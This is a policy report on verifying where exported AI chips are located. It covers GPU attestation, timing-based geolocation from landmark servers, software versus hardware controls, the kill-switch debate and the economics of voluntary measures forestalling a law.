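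Attestation can neither support nor refute Nvidia's denial that its GPUs contain backdoors, because a matching hash proves that the firmware is the version Nvidia built but doesn't show what it can do. If the firmware contained a hidden function, Nvidia would still publish its hash, the GPU would report the same hash, and Intel's verifier would return a pass.

Outsiders have trouble inspecting the firmware. Nvidia has published the source code of some components, including part of the driver and some attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the confidential-computing system remains closed. Acting as an untrusted server, they tried to read about 4.2 million addresses through which a server can reach the GPU's control settings. Confidential-computing mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. The researchers could not tell what these settings did and called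 on Nvidia to explain them. They also found that the server could read some of the control information passing between the processor and the GPU, though not the encrypted commands. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Approved firmware can therefore have weaknesses, and a GPU running it would still pass attestation.

Researchers with physical access to machines have undermined some attestation schemes. Vendors don't design the technology to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to Gu and colleagues' description of the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing. They add that these attacks are difficult on modern GPUs and likely to destroy the chip. That may reassure a customer who rents GPUs from an established cloud company, which would put its business at risk by tampering with them. But an export authority has to consider an owner who can keep the GPU in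 a private building for years and may have enough of them to risk breaking a few. For now, this owner has little reason to attack attestation, because an untampered GPU passes attestation wherever it is.

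## How location is inferred from reply times

A verifier can find out where a GPU is by timing the GPU's signed reply. A landmark server sends the GPU a random number, the GPU signs it and sends it back, and the server converts the delay into a distance.

### From a delay to a distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server receives the reply t milliseconds after sending the challenge, and the chip spent p of those milliseconds computing its answer. The signal was travelling for the remaining t − p milliseconds, and in that time it had to cover the distance twice, out and back. The chip is therefore at most this far from the server:

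200 × (t − p) / 2 km

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the same limit in terms of one-way travel time.

If we ignore p, a chip that replies in 10 ms to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur is within 1,000 km of it. The chip cannot be in Guangzhou, in southern China, because that is about 2,500 km away and a signal would need at least 25 ms to get there and back. If the reply takes 40 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, including Kuala Lumpur or Guangzhou.

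A nearby chip can still reply slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path and congestion delays it. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. An operator can also delay a reply on purpose, but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore describes the round-trip time as "one-sided evidence", meaning that a short delay proves that a chip is near, but a long one doesn't prove that it is far away.

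Ignoring p is the cautious choice. It counts the chip's computing time as travel time, which makes the circle's radius too large (by 100 km for every millisecond) but never too small. Subtracting too much is the more serious mistake because it can rule out the chip's actual location. If the verifier allows 5 ms for signing and the chip takes only 2 ms, the calculated radius is 300 km too short.

The verifier also has to choose what signal speed to assume. Radio and satellite signals travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with a fast enough private link could in theory get a reply from Guangzhou to Kuala Lumpur in just under 17 ms. A 10 ms reply would still rule out Guangzhou, but a 20 ms reply would not. Nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but such a limit makes the test harder for honest owners to pass. After some trials with real reply times,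 IAPS estimated that chips fairly close to a landmark might reply too slowly in more than half of cases.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could shorten delays with dark fibre (spare optical cable that carries no other traffic). This could mislead a verifier that estimates distance from typical internet delays, because a chip on an unusually fast line would look closer than it is. It would not invalidate the 200 km calculation, which already assumes a perfectly straight and uncongested cable.

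### Several landmarks

Each reply places the chip inside a circle around one server, so replies to several servers place it where all the circles overlap. If servers in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, which are about 300 km apart, each receive a reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of both cities. That area is far from China, but it includes parts of Malaysia, all of Singapore and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. The two replies therefore rule out China but don't show which of the three countries the chip is in, which could matter if an export licence names only one of them.

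It is hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on because a short distance changes the reply time very little. IAPS lists some pairs of cities where this could be a problem. The last column below applies the 200 km rule to the distances IAPS gives.

| Cities | Approximate distance | A server in the first city rules out the second if the reply takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland, and Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms |
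| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea, and Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms |

A data centre in Gdansk could meet the 1 ms limit only if it had a direct connection to a nearby landmark server. Otherwise its replies would look the same as replies from Kaliningrad.

The circles are smaller where there are more landmark servers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a limit of 79 km for a B200 (a Blackwell GPU) in a region with many landmarks, and 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest landmark was farther away. At 200 km per millisecond, those limits correspond to round-trip times of about 0.8 ms and 3 ms.

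Other methods estimate the most likely location instead of the farthest possible one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that uses past measurements to map the chip's probable locations for each landmark, then picks the place that best fits all the maps. According to IAPS, recent algorithms have achieved a median error under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed.

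Best-guess estimates of a chip's location are more precise than circles but easier to manipulate. Researchers developed most of them to check whether cloud companies had moved customers' data abroad to save money, and such a company has less reason to cheat than a smuggler. The circle is safer evidence for export enforcement because an operator who adds delay only makes it bigger, and it still contains the chip, while the same delay can move a best guess to the wrong country.

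### Why the chip must sign the reply

Timing alone shows only that some machine is nearby. The owner of a GPU in Guangzhou could rent an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur and have it answer the landmark server in 1 ms. Requiring the GPU to sign the random number prevents this. The computer in Kuala Lumpur doesn't have the GPU's private key, so it has to forward the number to Guangzhou and wait for the signed answer, which takes at least 25 ms over fibre.

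Ordinary internet geolocation, which does not use signed or timed replies, usually looks up an IP address, so a relay in another country can defeat it. The same relay would not help a smuggler against a signed and timed reply, because it would only make the reply take longer.

Satellite positioning is accurate to within about 3 to 100 metres by IAPS's figures, whereas timed replies are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. GPS would therefore be better for locating an honest owner's chip, if the signal reached it. But researchers have built GPS-faking equipment for about $200, and timed replies are harder for a dishonest owner to fake.

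A timed reply is secure only if the key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could copy it to a server in Kuala Lumpur, which would then sign as if it were the GPU. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method identified previously fingerprinted GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines a hardware fingerprint with the distance limit, for rented GPUs where the customer has no access to attestation.

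The landmark servers are another weak point. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who took control of one could report false travel times without tampering with the chip or the network. Anyone who relies on the result therefore has to trust the server operators as well as the chipmaker.

### What is known of Nvidia's method

Most public information about Nvidia's own version comes from a December 2025 Reuters report that other outlets repeated. In TRT World's account, an Nvidia official said the software estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature relied on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. Nvidia expected to introduce it first on Blackwell GPUs and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

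Reply times can indicate which country a chip is in, but not its address. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate the country, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

Country-level accuracy would be enough to tell Malaysia from China. But the comparison with internet services is not very reassuring, because those services work well mainly for people who have no reason to hide their location. It suggests how far off the estimate might be for a cooperative customer, but not how the method would perform against an operator who reroutes traffic or adds delay.

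That would depend on details missing from all three accounts, such as the number and location of Nvidia's servers and the longest delay that Nvidia accepts. The most important detail is whether the GPU itself signs the reply that the server times. If the telemetry agent answers the timing message and the GPU signs a separate attestation report later in the day, an operator could answer the timing message from a computer in Malaysia, send the attestation request to a GPU in China, and pass both checks. A sound location check therefore has to time the same reply that the GPU signs.

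Version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a dashboard that shows hardware details, usage graphs and fault alerts for each machine, but no reply time, distance from a server or measured location. The only geographical information is the compute zone, which operators still chose by hand in that version. Operators could also produce an inventory report for a single zone, so a report for a zone named "Malaysia" would have listed every machine the operator had assigned to it, including any that were in Guangzhou.

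The automatic location assignment that later replaced this might work by timing replies, looking up the IP address or reading a setting on the server. These methods would deserve very different amounts of trust, because a relay could defeat the IP lookup and the operator could edit the setting. A BIS auditor who receives a report that places 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia would need to know which method determined that location.

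### The H100 demonstration and the cost of checking

The general technique doesn't need Nvidia's newest hardware. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with H100 chips, in which the landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. Avellar and Grunewald call it a "rudimentary" prototype. Neither account gives the number of GPUs, the delays or the error in the estimated distance. The demonstration is good evidence that an existing GPU can take part in a timed check and that rented servers can act as landmarks, but it provides no evidence that the check would withstand an owner trying to cheat. It also suggests that Nvidia could offer some location check for Hopper GPUs, which Fleet Intelligence does not yet attest.

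Landmark servers account for most of the expected cost. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 of them at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald give the same range and add less than $1 million for developing the firmware. IAPS's original paper estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. At $25,000 a year each, that would pay for only about 13 servers over three years, so the estimate was presumably based on a much smaller network or much cheaper servers. Renting capacity, as in the H100 demonstration, might reduce the higher estimate.

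Even the higher estimate, $12.5 million a year, is only $125 per GPU when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers. The cost per GPU would fall as more GPUs used the same servers. Inspections don't get cheaper in this way because somebody has to travel to each site.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the methods in a study that Infobae dates to September 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded that the two best ways to verify a chip's location were timed replies, which they call ping-based location verification, and physical inspections. Their cost-benefit analysis found timed replies more cost-effective, according to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, and they expect the best system to combine them with a few inspections. Infobae, relying on MIT Technology Review, describes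 the signal system as the cheapest option, which is a slightly different claim because a cheap method can still be poor value if it misses most diversions.

Avellar and Grunewald compared a wider range of methods and rated how effective each would be. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of export documents | Low | Companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership |
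| On-site inspections | High | They need a lot of staff, and operators can stage them |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | Medium | AI can generate a false video feed |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | The same, although unexpected instructions make it harder |
| Requests to return randomly chosen chips | High | Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff |
| Timed replies | High | They work only once a chip is installed and connected |

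The weakness in the last row is serious, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply to a landmark server. If a shell company in Malaysia shipped its GPUs on to China without ever switching them on, the authorities could not detect the journey from timed replies. They would know only that some GPUs sold to Malaysia had never replied.

Inspections could find the empty warehouse, but they have failed in other ways. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Requesting a signed reply would have exposed the replicas at once, since they had no working GPU to produce one. Avellar and Grunewald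 therefore suggest that inspectors check serial numbers first, then confirm a chip's identity by attestation while it is running.

### When a chip does not reply

When reporting is optional, a chip's silence is weak evidence because many honest owners never enrol. It is slightly stronger evidence if the chip used to reply and then stopped. IAPS lists this as a sign that should prompt an investigation, along with an impossible location, such as the middle of the Pacific, and a sudden change in a chip's usual delay. But in an optional scheme nobody has to explain why a chip stopped replying, and new network equipment could also change the delay.

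A legal requirement to use location monitoring would make the owner account for every chip that failed to answer. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary in favour of the Chip Security Act, acknowledges that Nvidia already offers location monitoring but argues that a "mandatory, standardized requirement to use it" is missing.

Some chips would still stop replying for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would lose about 45 a year, and an authority that treated each one as smuggled would waste most of its time. If 2,000 stopped replying in the same week and never resumed, hardware faults would be an unlikely explanation, but a network failure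 or the sale of a building might explain it.

The return requests in the table above could help separate these cases. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could make the same request for chips that had stopped replying. An owner can post a broken GPU, but would find it hard to bring one back from a Chinese data centre in two days.

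A duty to reply would not be enough alone. The owner of the GPU in Guangzhou could comply by answering the server in Kuala Lumpur after 40 ms, using a genuine signature and stating nothing false. The Heritage Foundation argues that added delay would expose the smuggler, because it enlarges the area where the chip might be and companies would have to report a suspicious result. Delay would expose the smuggler only if the rules set a maximum reply time and treat a slower reply as a failure.

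For Kuala Lumpur, a limit of 25 ms would rule out Guangzhou but not the Chinese island of Hainan, which is only about 1,900 km away. Ruling out Hainan too would require a limit of 19 ms, or less than 13 ms to allow for radio and satellite links. With each reduction, more honest owners in Malaysia would fail the check because their traffic takes an indirect route. The authorities could then pay for more landmark servers near those owners' data centres, or inspect any that fail.

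## Controls in software and controls in silicon

A timed location check needs a program to pass the landmark server's challenge to the GPU and return the signed reply. Fleet Intelligence puts its agent on the customer's server. Nvidia could instead put such a control in the driver or firmware, or build circuits for it into future GPUs. The layer determines how easily the owner can remove the control and the maker can repair it.

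### Four places for a control

| Layer | Who can remove it | Who can repair it | Does it reach chips already sold? | How far a flaw spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the server | Anyone who administers the server | The vendor, or anyone if the code is open | Yes, if the operator installs it | Servers running the faulty version |
| Driver | The administrator, by installing a modified driver | The vendor, and others for the open parts | Yes, if the operator installs it | Servers running the faulty version |
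| Signed firmware | Only the chipmaker, unless someone finds a flaw or attacks the chip physically | The chipmaker | Yes, if the owner installs the update | Every chip running the faulty version |
| Circuits and keys fixed at manufacture | Nobody, without physically altering the chip | Usually nobody, until the next generation | No | Every chip of that design, or one chip if only its own key leaks |

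A control that runs as a program on the server is the easiest kind to repair. In October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia tool for monitoring GPUs, that let an attacker crash the monitoring without logging in. Nvidia fixed it in a new version, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), so operators only had to update. But an operator who wanted to avoid monitoring could have deleted the tool just as quickly.

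Operators have less freedom with firmware. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs check firmware signatures and have rollback protection, which stops a GPU from returning to an older release, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank. But the owner still decides whether to install an update. If Nvidia added a location check to its firmware, a cooperative data centre in Malaysia would soon have it, but the owner of a diverted GPU in Shanghai could keep the old version.

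Chipmakers cannot build new circuits into chips they have already sold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists retrofitted hardware as a separate option from hardware built into the chip. Retrofitting could cover older chips, but someone would need physical access to each one, which smugglers would be unlikely to allow.

### What firmware could do on existing chips

Firmware could restrict a chip's use as well as report its location. In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed updating the firmware of exported AI chips to require an operating licence, starting with exports to places where diversion was likely. Later chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that any attempt to alter them would leave permanent traces for an inspector to find. Full tamper-proofing would come last and reduce the need for inspections.

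The firmware stage, like attestation, is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the chip. CNAS doubted that Nvidia's firmware protections would withstand such an attacker. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest kind to deploy, but in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) he agrees with CNAS and warns that a sophisticated attacker could concentrate on a single point, such as where the chip checks its licence.

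His alternative is to put thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as routing data, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, which the owner forwards to the licence issuer. A valid signed licence increases the allowance, each operation reduces it, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. The design therefore doesn't rely on a shutdown command, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

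To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. The drawback, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective barrier around them. The main alternative, one supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

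Existing GPUs might also report how much computing they do. The H100 already has counters for its operations and data transfers. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a dishonest owner, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible to firmware. They would suit a cloud company that wants to cooperate with its regulator.

### How long new silicon would take

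Estimates for software and firmware changes run from about six months to a year. In 2025 Transformer cited an IAPS estimate that deploying location checks could take as little as six months. Petrie told the same publication that the key the checks need is already inside Nvidia's processors. A 2026 survey by Avellar and Grunewald covered only methods that could be in place within about a year, including timed replies.

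New silicon takes longer. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection against tampering. Ansari gave the same range in April 2026 and added four years for the new chips to become widespread. He took both figures from Aarne and colleagues, who wrote the CNAS report, so his isn't an independent estimate. Transformer gives two to three years for a major change of chip architecture, which falls within the CNAS range.

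There is little evidence that serious work has begun. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* relayed the view that hardware enforcement consists largely of policy proposals, without designs engineers could build. If chipmakers started in January 2027, they would have hardened chips between July 2028 and January 2031, based on the CNAS range. With four more years for deployment, those chips would be widespread between July 2032 and January 2035.

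The second stage of the Chip Security Act comes about four years after enactment, which roughly matches the longer development estimate. But most chips in use by then could still be older ones. Because of this delay, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends doing the research before governments need the result.

Putting controls in silicon can also raise manufacturing costs. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon said his company studied location tracking for its microcontrollers in 2020. Final programming and testing in secure rooms would have turned a $2 part into a $5 part, and Infineon decided against it. A few extra dollars would matter much less on a data-centre GPU, so for Nvidia the delay is probably the larger obstacle.

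### Reber's argument against built-in controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and some American politicians wanted a way to disable smuggled GPUs.

Reber argues that a remote control built into a chip is a single point of failure, that attackers will find it, and that any flaw in it will be permanent. He cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as proof. He distinguishes this from optional software that the user controls, such as the features that help people find a lost phone.

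Reber wants several layers of protection, so that no one weakness can shut a system down. Petrie's thousands of blocks mainly stop an owner from running a chip without permission. They help less against an outsider who turns chips off, which Reber also fears, because they all depend on the same licence issuer. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys would disable the chips permanently. He proposes backups in several places, and licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips at once. Because a thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences, Petrie would also require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the keys.

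Nvidia's GPUs already have a control of this kind, which is the better objection to Reber's claim that such controls are "always a bad idea". The GPUs load only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so someone who stole the signing key could sign firmware that stops a GPU and try to get owners to install it. Nvidia accepts that risk because requiring its signature keeps other attackers out. Reber's claim is therefore too strong, but the risks and benefits of each new control still need to be compared, and the risks of a kill switch might well outweigh its benefits.

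Attackers will probably find the control, but the damage depends on what it lets them do. Lava, which found the flaw in DCGM Exporter, also collected data from monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. It could read the models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The leak was embarrassing and could help a thief or a rival, but reading an identifier doesn't stop a GPU from working.

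Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who supports location checks, makes the same distinction in Semiconductor Engineering. In his view, location verification adds no real opening for attackers, but remote shutdown could. Whoever controls the shutdown might use it because of inconsistent location data, or an outsider might gain access to it. Software experts whom Reuters consulted also thought that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder.

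A control that only reports location therefore avoids the worst risk of a kill switch but shares some others. Its records can leak, and a false alarm can bring inspectors to an honest company or delay its next shipment. Such a control can also become part of a kill switch. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026) explains that telemetry alone does not shut down a chip but can supply the data on which firmware or a security policy bases a shutdown.

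Some policy experts warned that a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Foster's plan for a separate bill on compulsory operating licences gives the warning some support.

Foreign customers may not care about the distinction. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a sentence in which the Chinese regulator complains about both location tracking and remote shutdown. Transformer suggests that both hurt Nvidia commercially in the same way, by reducing trust abroad. That gives Nvidia a reason to oppose a location requirement even if the technology is safe.

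Reber's strongest point is that flaws in hardware last, and Petrie's design illustrates it. Each block checks licences with a public key built into the circuit. If a thief copied the matching private key, the issuer could not replace the public key in chips already sold. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches different keys. A design error could also block legitimate use, and no update could change the circuit.

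The concern that hardware is permanent doesn't apply to software or firmware, which the vendor can update. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chipmakers could satisfy the Chip Security Act through timed replies and a software update. If so, the permanence of hardware is a reason to be careful with later, stronger controls, but hardly an argument against the bill's first stage.

The National Security Agency introduced the Clipper chip in 1993. It encrypted communications but let government officials decrypt them through key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government abandoned the programme after strong opposition.

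The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons why timed replies differ from Clipper: they need no new hardware, they reveal nothing about the data on the chip, and companies would run the checks openly, whereas Clipper relied on secret algorithms. The difference in access to data matters most, because a flaw in Clipper could expose private messages, while a flaw in a location check would mostly expose or falsify information about where a machine is.

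The Clipper analogy fits a built-in licence better, because owners would have to trust an outside authority to protect its keys. But Clipper is still poor evidence against security hardware in general. CNAS also considers Clipper a design to avoid, but contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops. The Secure Enclave helps deter theft by ensuring that a device runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems, and it gives no government a way to read the owner's data.

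The comparison with phone tracking works for privacy, since a user who distrusts optional software can switch it off. It works badly for enforcement, because a phone's owner wants to find a stolen phone, while a company that diverts its own GPUs wants to hide them. A software agent on the server may not help even against an ordinary thief, who can wipe the disk and install a new operating system.

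A tool that users can remove can still deter them if someone notices the removal and can respond. For example, Nvidia could refuse to sell more GPUs to a neocloud that stopped reporting. That would matter to a neocloud that expects to expand, but not to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

### Two separate choices

Software and hardware controls can each be either voluntary or required by law, though Reber's advice to promote "smart software tools, not dangerous hardware traps" makes software sound voluntary and hardware sound compulsory.

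| | Voluntary | Required by law |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia first offered it | A software location check used to comply with the Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it |
| **Silicon** | The secret key that Nvidia burns into each GPU for attestation | The licence-checking security module that CNAS wants in all high-performance data-centre AI chips, if the government mandated it |

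Both examples in the right-hand column are still proposals. Nvidia's requirement for non-US neoclouds fits neither column neatly, since those companies must run the software although no law requires it. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with Reber's own test, because the software is no longer optional for them.

A voluntary control in silicon can be harder to remove than a legally required one in software. No law made Nvidia put an attestation key in its GPUs, but customers cannot take the key out. If a law required a monitoring program, customers could quickly uninstall it, though they would risk a penalty.

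Supporters of the Act also mix up the two choices. Reber wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him in defence of the bill but starts the quotation after the word "optional". A software location check need not be a backdoor, but a legal duty to run it would take away part of the choice Reber was defending, and leaving the software under the owner's control would make the check easier to evade.

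The press has confused what a control could do with what a bill would require. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* reported that Foster's bipartisan bill would stop smuggled chips from starting up, but the bill he sponsored, the Chip Security Act, would only require a way to detect diversion.

Fleet Intelligence combines a removable software agent with attestation that depends on a secret key inside the GPU. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays a report from The Register, describes the GPU's built-in certificate as authenticating all the telemetry, including temperature, power use and network delay. Nvidia's documentation describes signed evidence only for the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, so the article may have merged two streams of data. Even if the GPU did sign the agent's delay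 measurements, the agent could have supplied false ones.

A law that accepts software controls therefore still depends on how the chips were designed. Nvidia could add a signed location check to its recent GPUs because it had already given them keys for confidential computing. A maker whose AI chips had no such key could not add one with a software update. Since the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification, that maker would probably have to rely on audits or company statements until its next generation of chips.

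## When voluntary measures forestall law

By offering services like Fleet Intelligence, a chipmaker might persuade lawmakers that they needn't act, or can settle for less. Economists and political scientists often call this "preemption," but in American law that term means that a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it. Congress could pre-empt state rules, for example, by passing a chip-location law that barred states from adding their own. A company's product has no such legal force, so "forestalling" is the clearer term.

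Industry has sometimes said openly that it wants to avoid regulation by acting first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of a home appliance trade association, who argued that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". According to Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, firms try to show citizens, activists and politicians that they are already dealing with the problem, so that strict regulation seems unnecessary (Stanford GSB, 2019).

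### The argument and what would refute it

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The offering lowers the perceived need for a law | People who know about the offering want a law as much as people who don't, or want it more |
| Legislators, or the public they answer to, act on that perception | The bill advances unchanged, or stalls for reasons unconnected with the offering |
| The offering achieves less than the law would have | The offering covers as many chips and exposes as much diversion as the law would have in practice |

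The first two premises are enough to show that a voluntary service forestalls a law. The third is about whether this does any harm, since the public would lose little without a mandate if a voluntary service worked as well.

The third premise also depends on which law we compare the offering with. An optional software agent looks weak compared with a law that requires a signed, timed reply from every exported chip, but it looks better against the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which a company could satisfy with periodic audits.

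The table does not cover Nvidia's motives. The company could have weakened the case for a law even if it wrote its software only to keep GPUs running, or it could have hoped to stop a law and failed.

### The bargain between a firm and a regulator

The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled voluntary agreements in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a polluting firm and a regulator can agree on voluntary measures, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandate.

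In a simple version of this bargain, p is the chance of a mandate if there is no agreement, and C is what the mandate would cost the firm. Refusing to agree therefore has an expected cost of p × C, and the firm will volunteer measures that cost up to that amount, though it would rather offer less. If C is 100, the firm will volunteer at most 30 when the chance of a mandate is 0.3, and at most 80 when the chance is 0.8.

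The regulator also has to compare a voluntary agreement with holding out for the mandate. Suppose the mandate would cost the firm 100 and prevent harm worth 200. If p, the probability that it is enacted, is 0.3, a regulator who holds out can expect to prevent harm worth 60. Suppose also that a firm that chooses its own methods prevents harm worth 2.5 for every 1 it spends, compared with 2 under the mandate. Voluntary measures that cost the firm 24 would then prevent the same 60, and the firm is willing to spend up to 30, its expected cost under the mandate. Any spending between 24 and 30 leaves both sides better off. When p is 0.8, the range is 64 to 80.

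Segerson and Miceli found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, partly because voluntary measures can save compliance and administrative costs. A greater threat of legislation generally leads to a larger reduction in pollution. If the threat is great enough, the reduction can reach the level that is best for society, although nothing guarantees this.

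A weak threat of legislation lowers both what a firm will offer and what a regulator will accept. A regulator may therefore knowingly accept a feeble voluntary measure, since the alternative may be no measure at all.

The Commerce Department does not control Congress, so it cannot promise Nvidia that a bill will be dropped in return for the firm's cooperation. Offering a voluntary service can still be worthwhile if it makes a mandate less likely or less strict. Suppose a mandate would cost the firm 100. Lowering its probability from 0.8 to 0.5 saves an expected 30. If the probability stays at 0.8 but lawmakers weaken the mandate so that it costs 60, the expected saving is 32. A firm may also volunteer something small before bargaining starts, because a regulator who already has part of what they want has less reason to press for a law.

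Outsiders don't know p or C for Nvidia. C would include the engineering and any sales lost to foreign customers who distrust a tracked chip. Nvidia also gets fault data from Fleet Intelligence, so it might have offered the software even if p were zero. The threat of a law is a more natural explanation for the neocloud requirement, which Nvidia announced the day before Huang was due to face members of Congress, but the timing alone does not prove it.

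When several firms are involved, each would like the others to pay for the measures that forestall a law. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. If AMD expected Nvidia's efforts to satisfy Congress, it would have little reason to build its own tracking service.

### Why supporters of a law might settle for less

As far as is publicly known, Nvidia did not negotiate Fleet Intelligence with a regulator. The service better fits what Segerson (2020), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Food Safety Approaches*, calls unilateral commitments, where firms take the initiative and the government plays no active part in shaping what they do. Maxwell and colleagues modelled this situation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000).

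Their model starts from the fact that getting a law passed takes time and money, because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees the cuts and decides whether to campaign for more. If it does, the firms and the public both lobby, and the government decides on any further cuts.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign for it would cost the public 20. The public would gain 30 by campaigning, so voluntary cuts worth a little more than 30 might be enough to prevent the campaign. The firms can offer less than the law would require because they spare the public the cost of fighting for it. If a campaign cost more than 50, nobody would start one and the firms would not need to offer anything. If it cost only 2, the firms would have to offer about 48 and might prefer to fight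 the campaign.

A voluntary service offered late may be unable to stop a bill. Once sponsors have drafted a text, found allies and won over congressional leaders, they have done most of the work of campaigning. To persuade them to drop the bill, chipmakers would have to offer nearly as much as it would require.

Maxwell and colleagues also found conditions under which forestalling benefits both firms and the public. The firms must gain, or they would not do it. The public gains because voluntary cuts would improve the result of a campaign. The government would require fewer further cuts, but this reduction would be smaller than the voluntary cuts, so total cuts would rise, and the public would spend less on lobbying. If people still prefer not to campaign, they must be better off than if they had fought firms that had done nothing. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect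 on how well extra lobbying by the other side works.

The result is relative to what politics would otherwise have produced. In the same model, lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society, because there are many consumers and each tends to leave the lobbying to others. Voluntary cuts can be even further from the best level.

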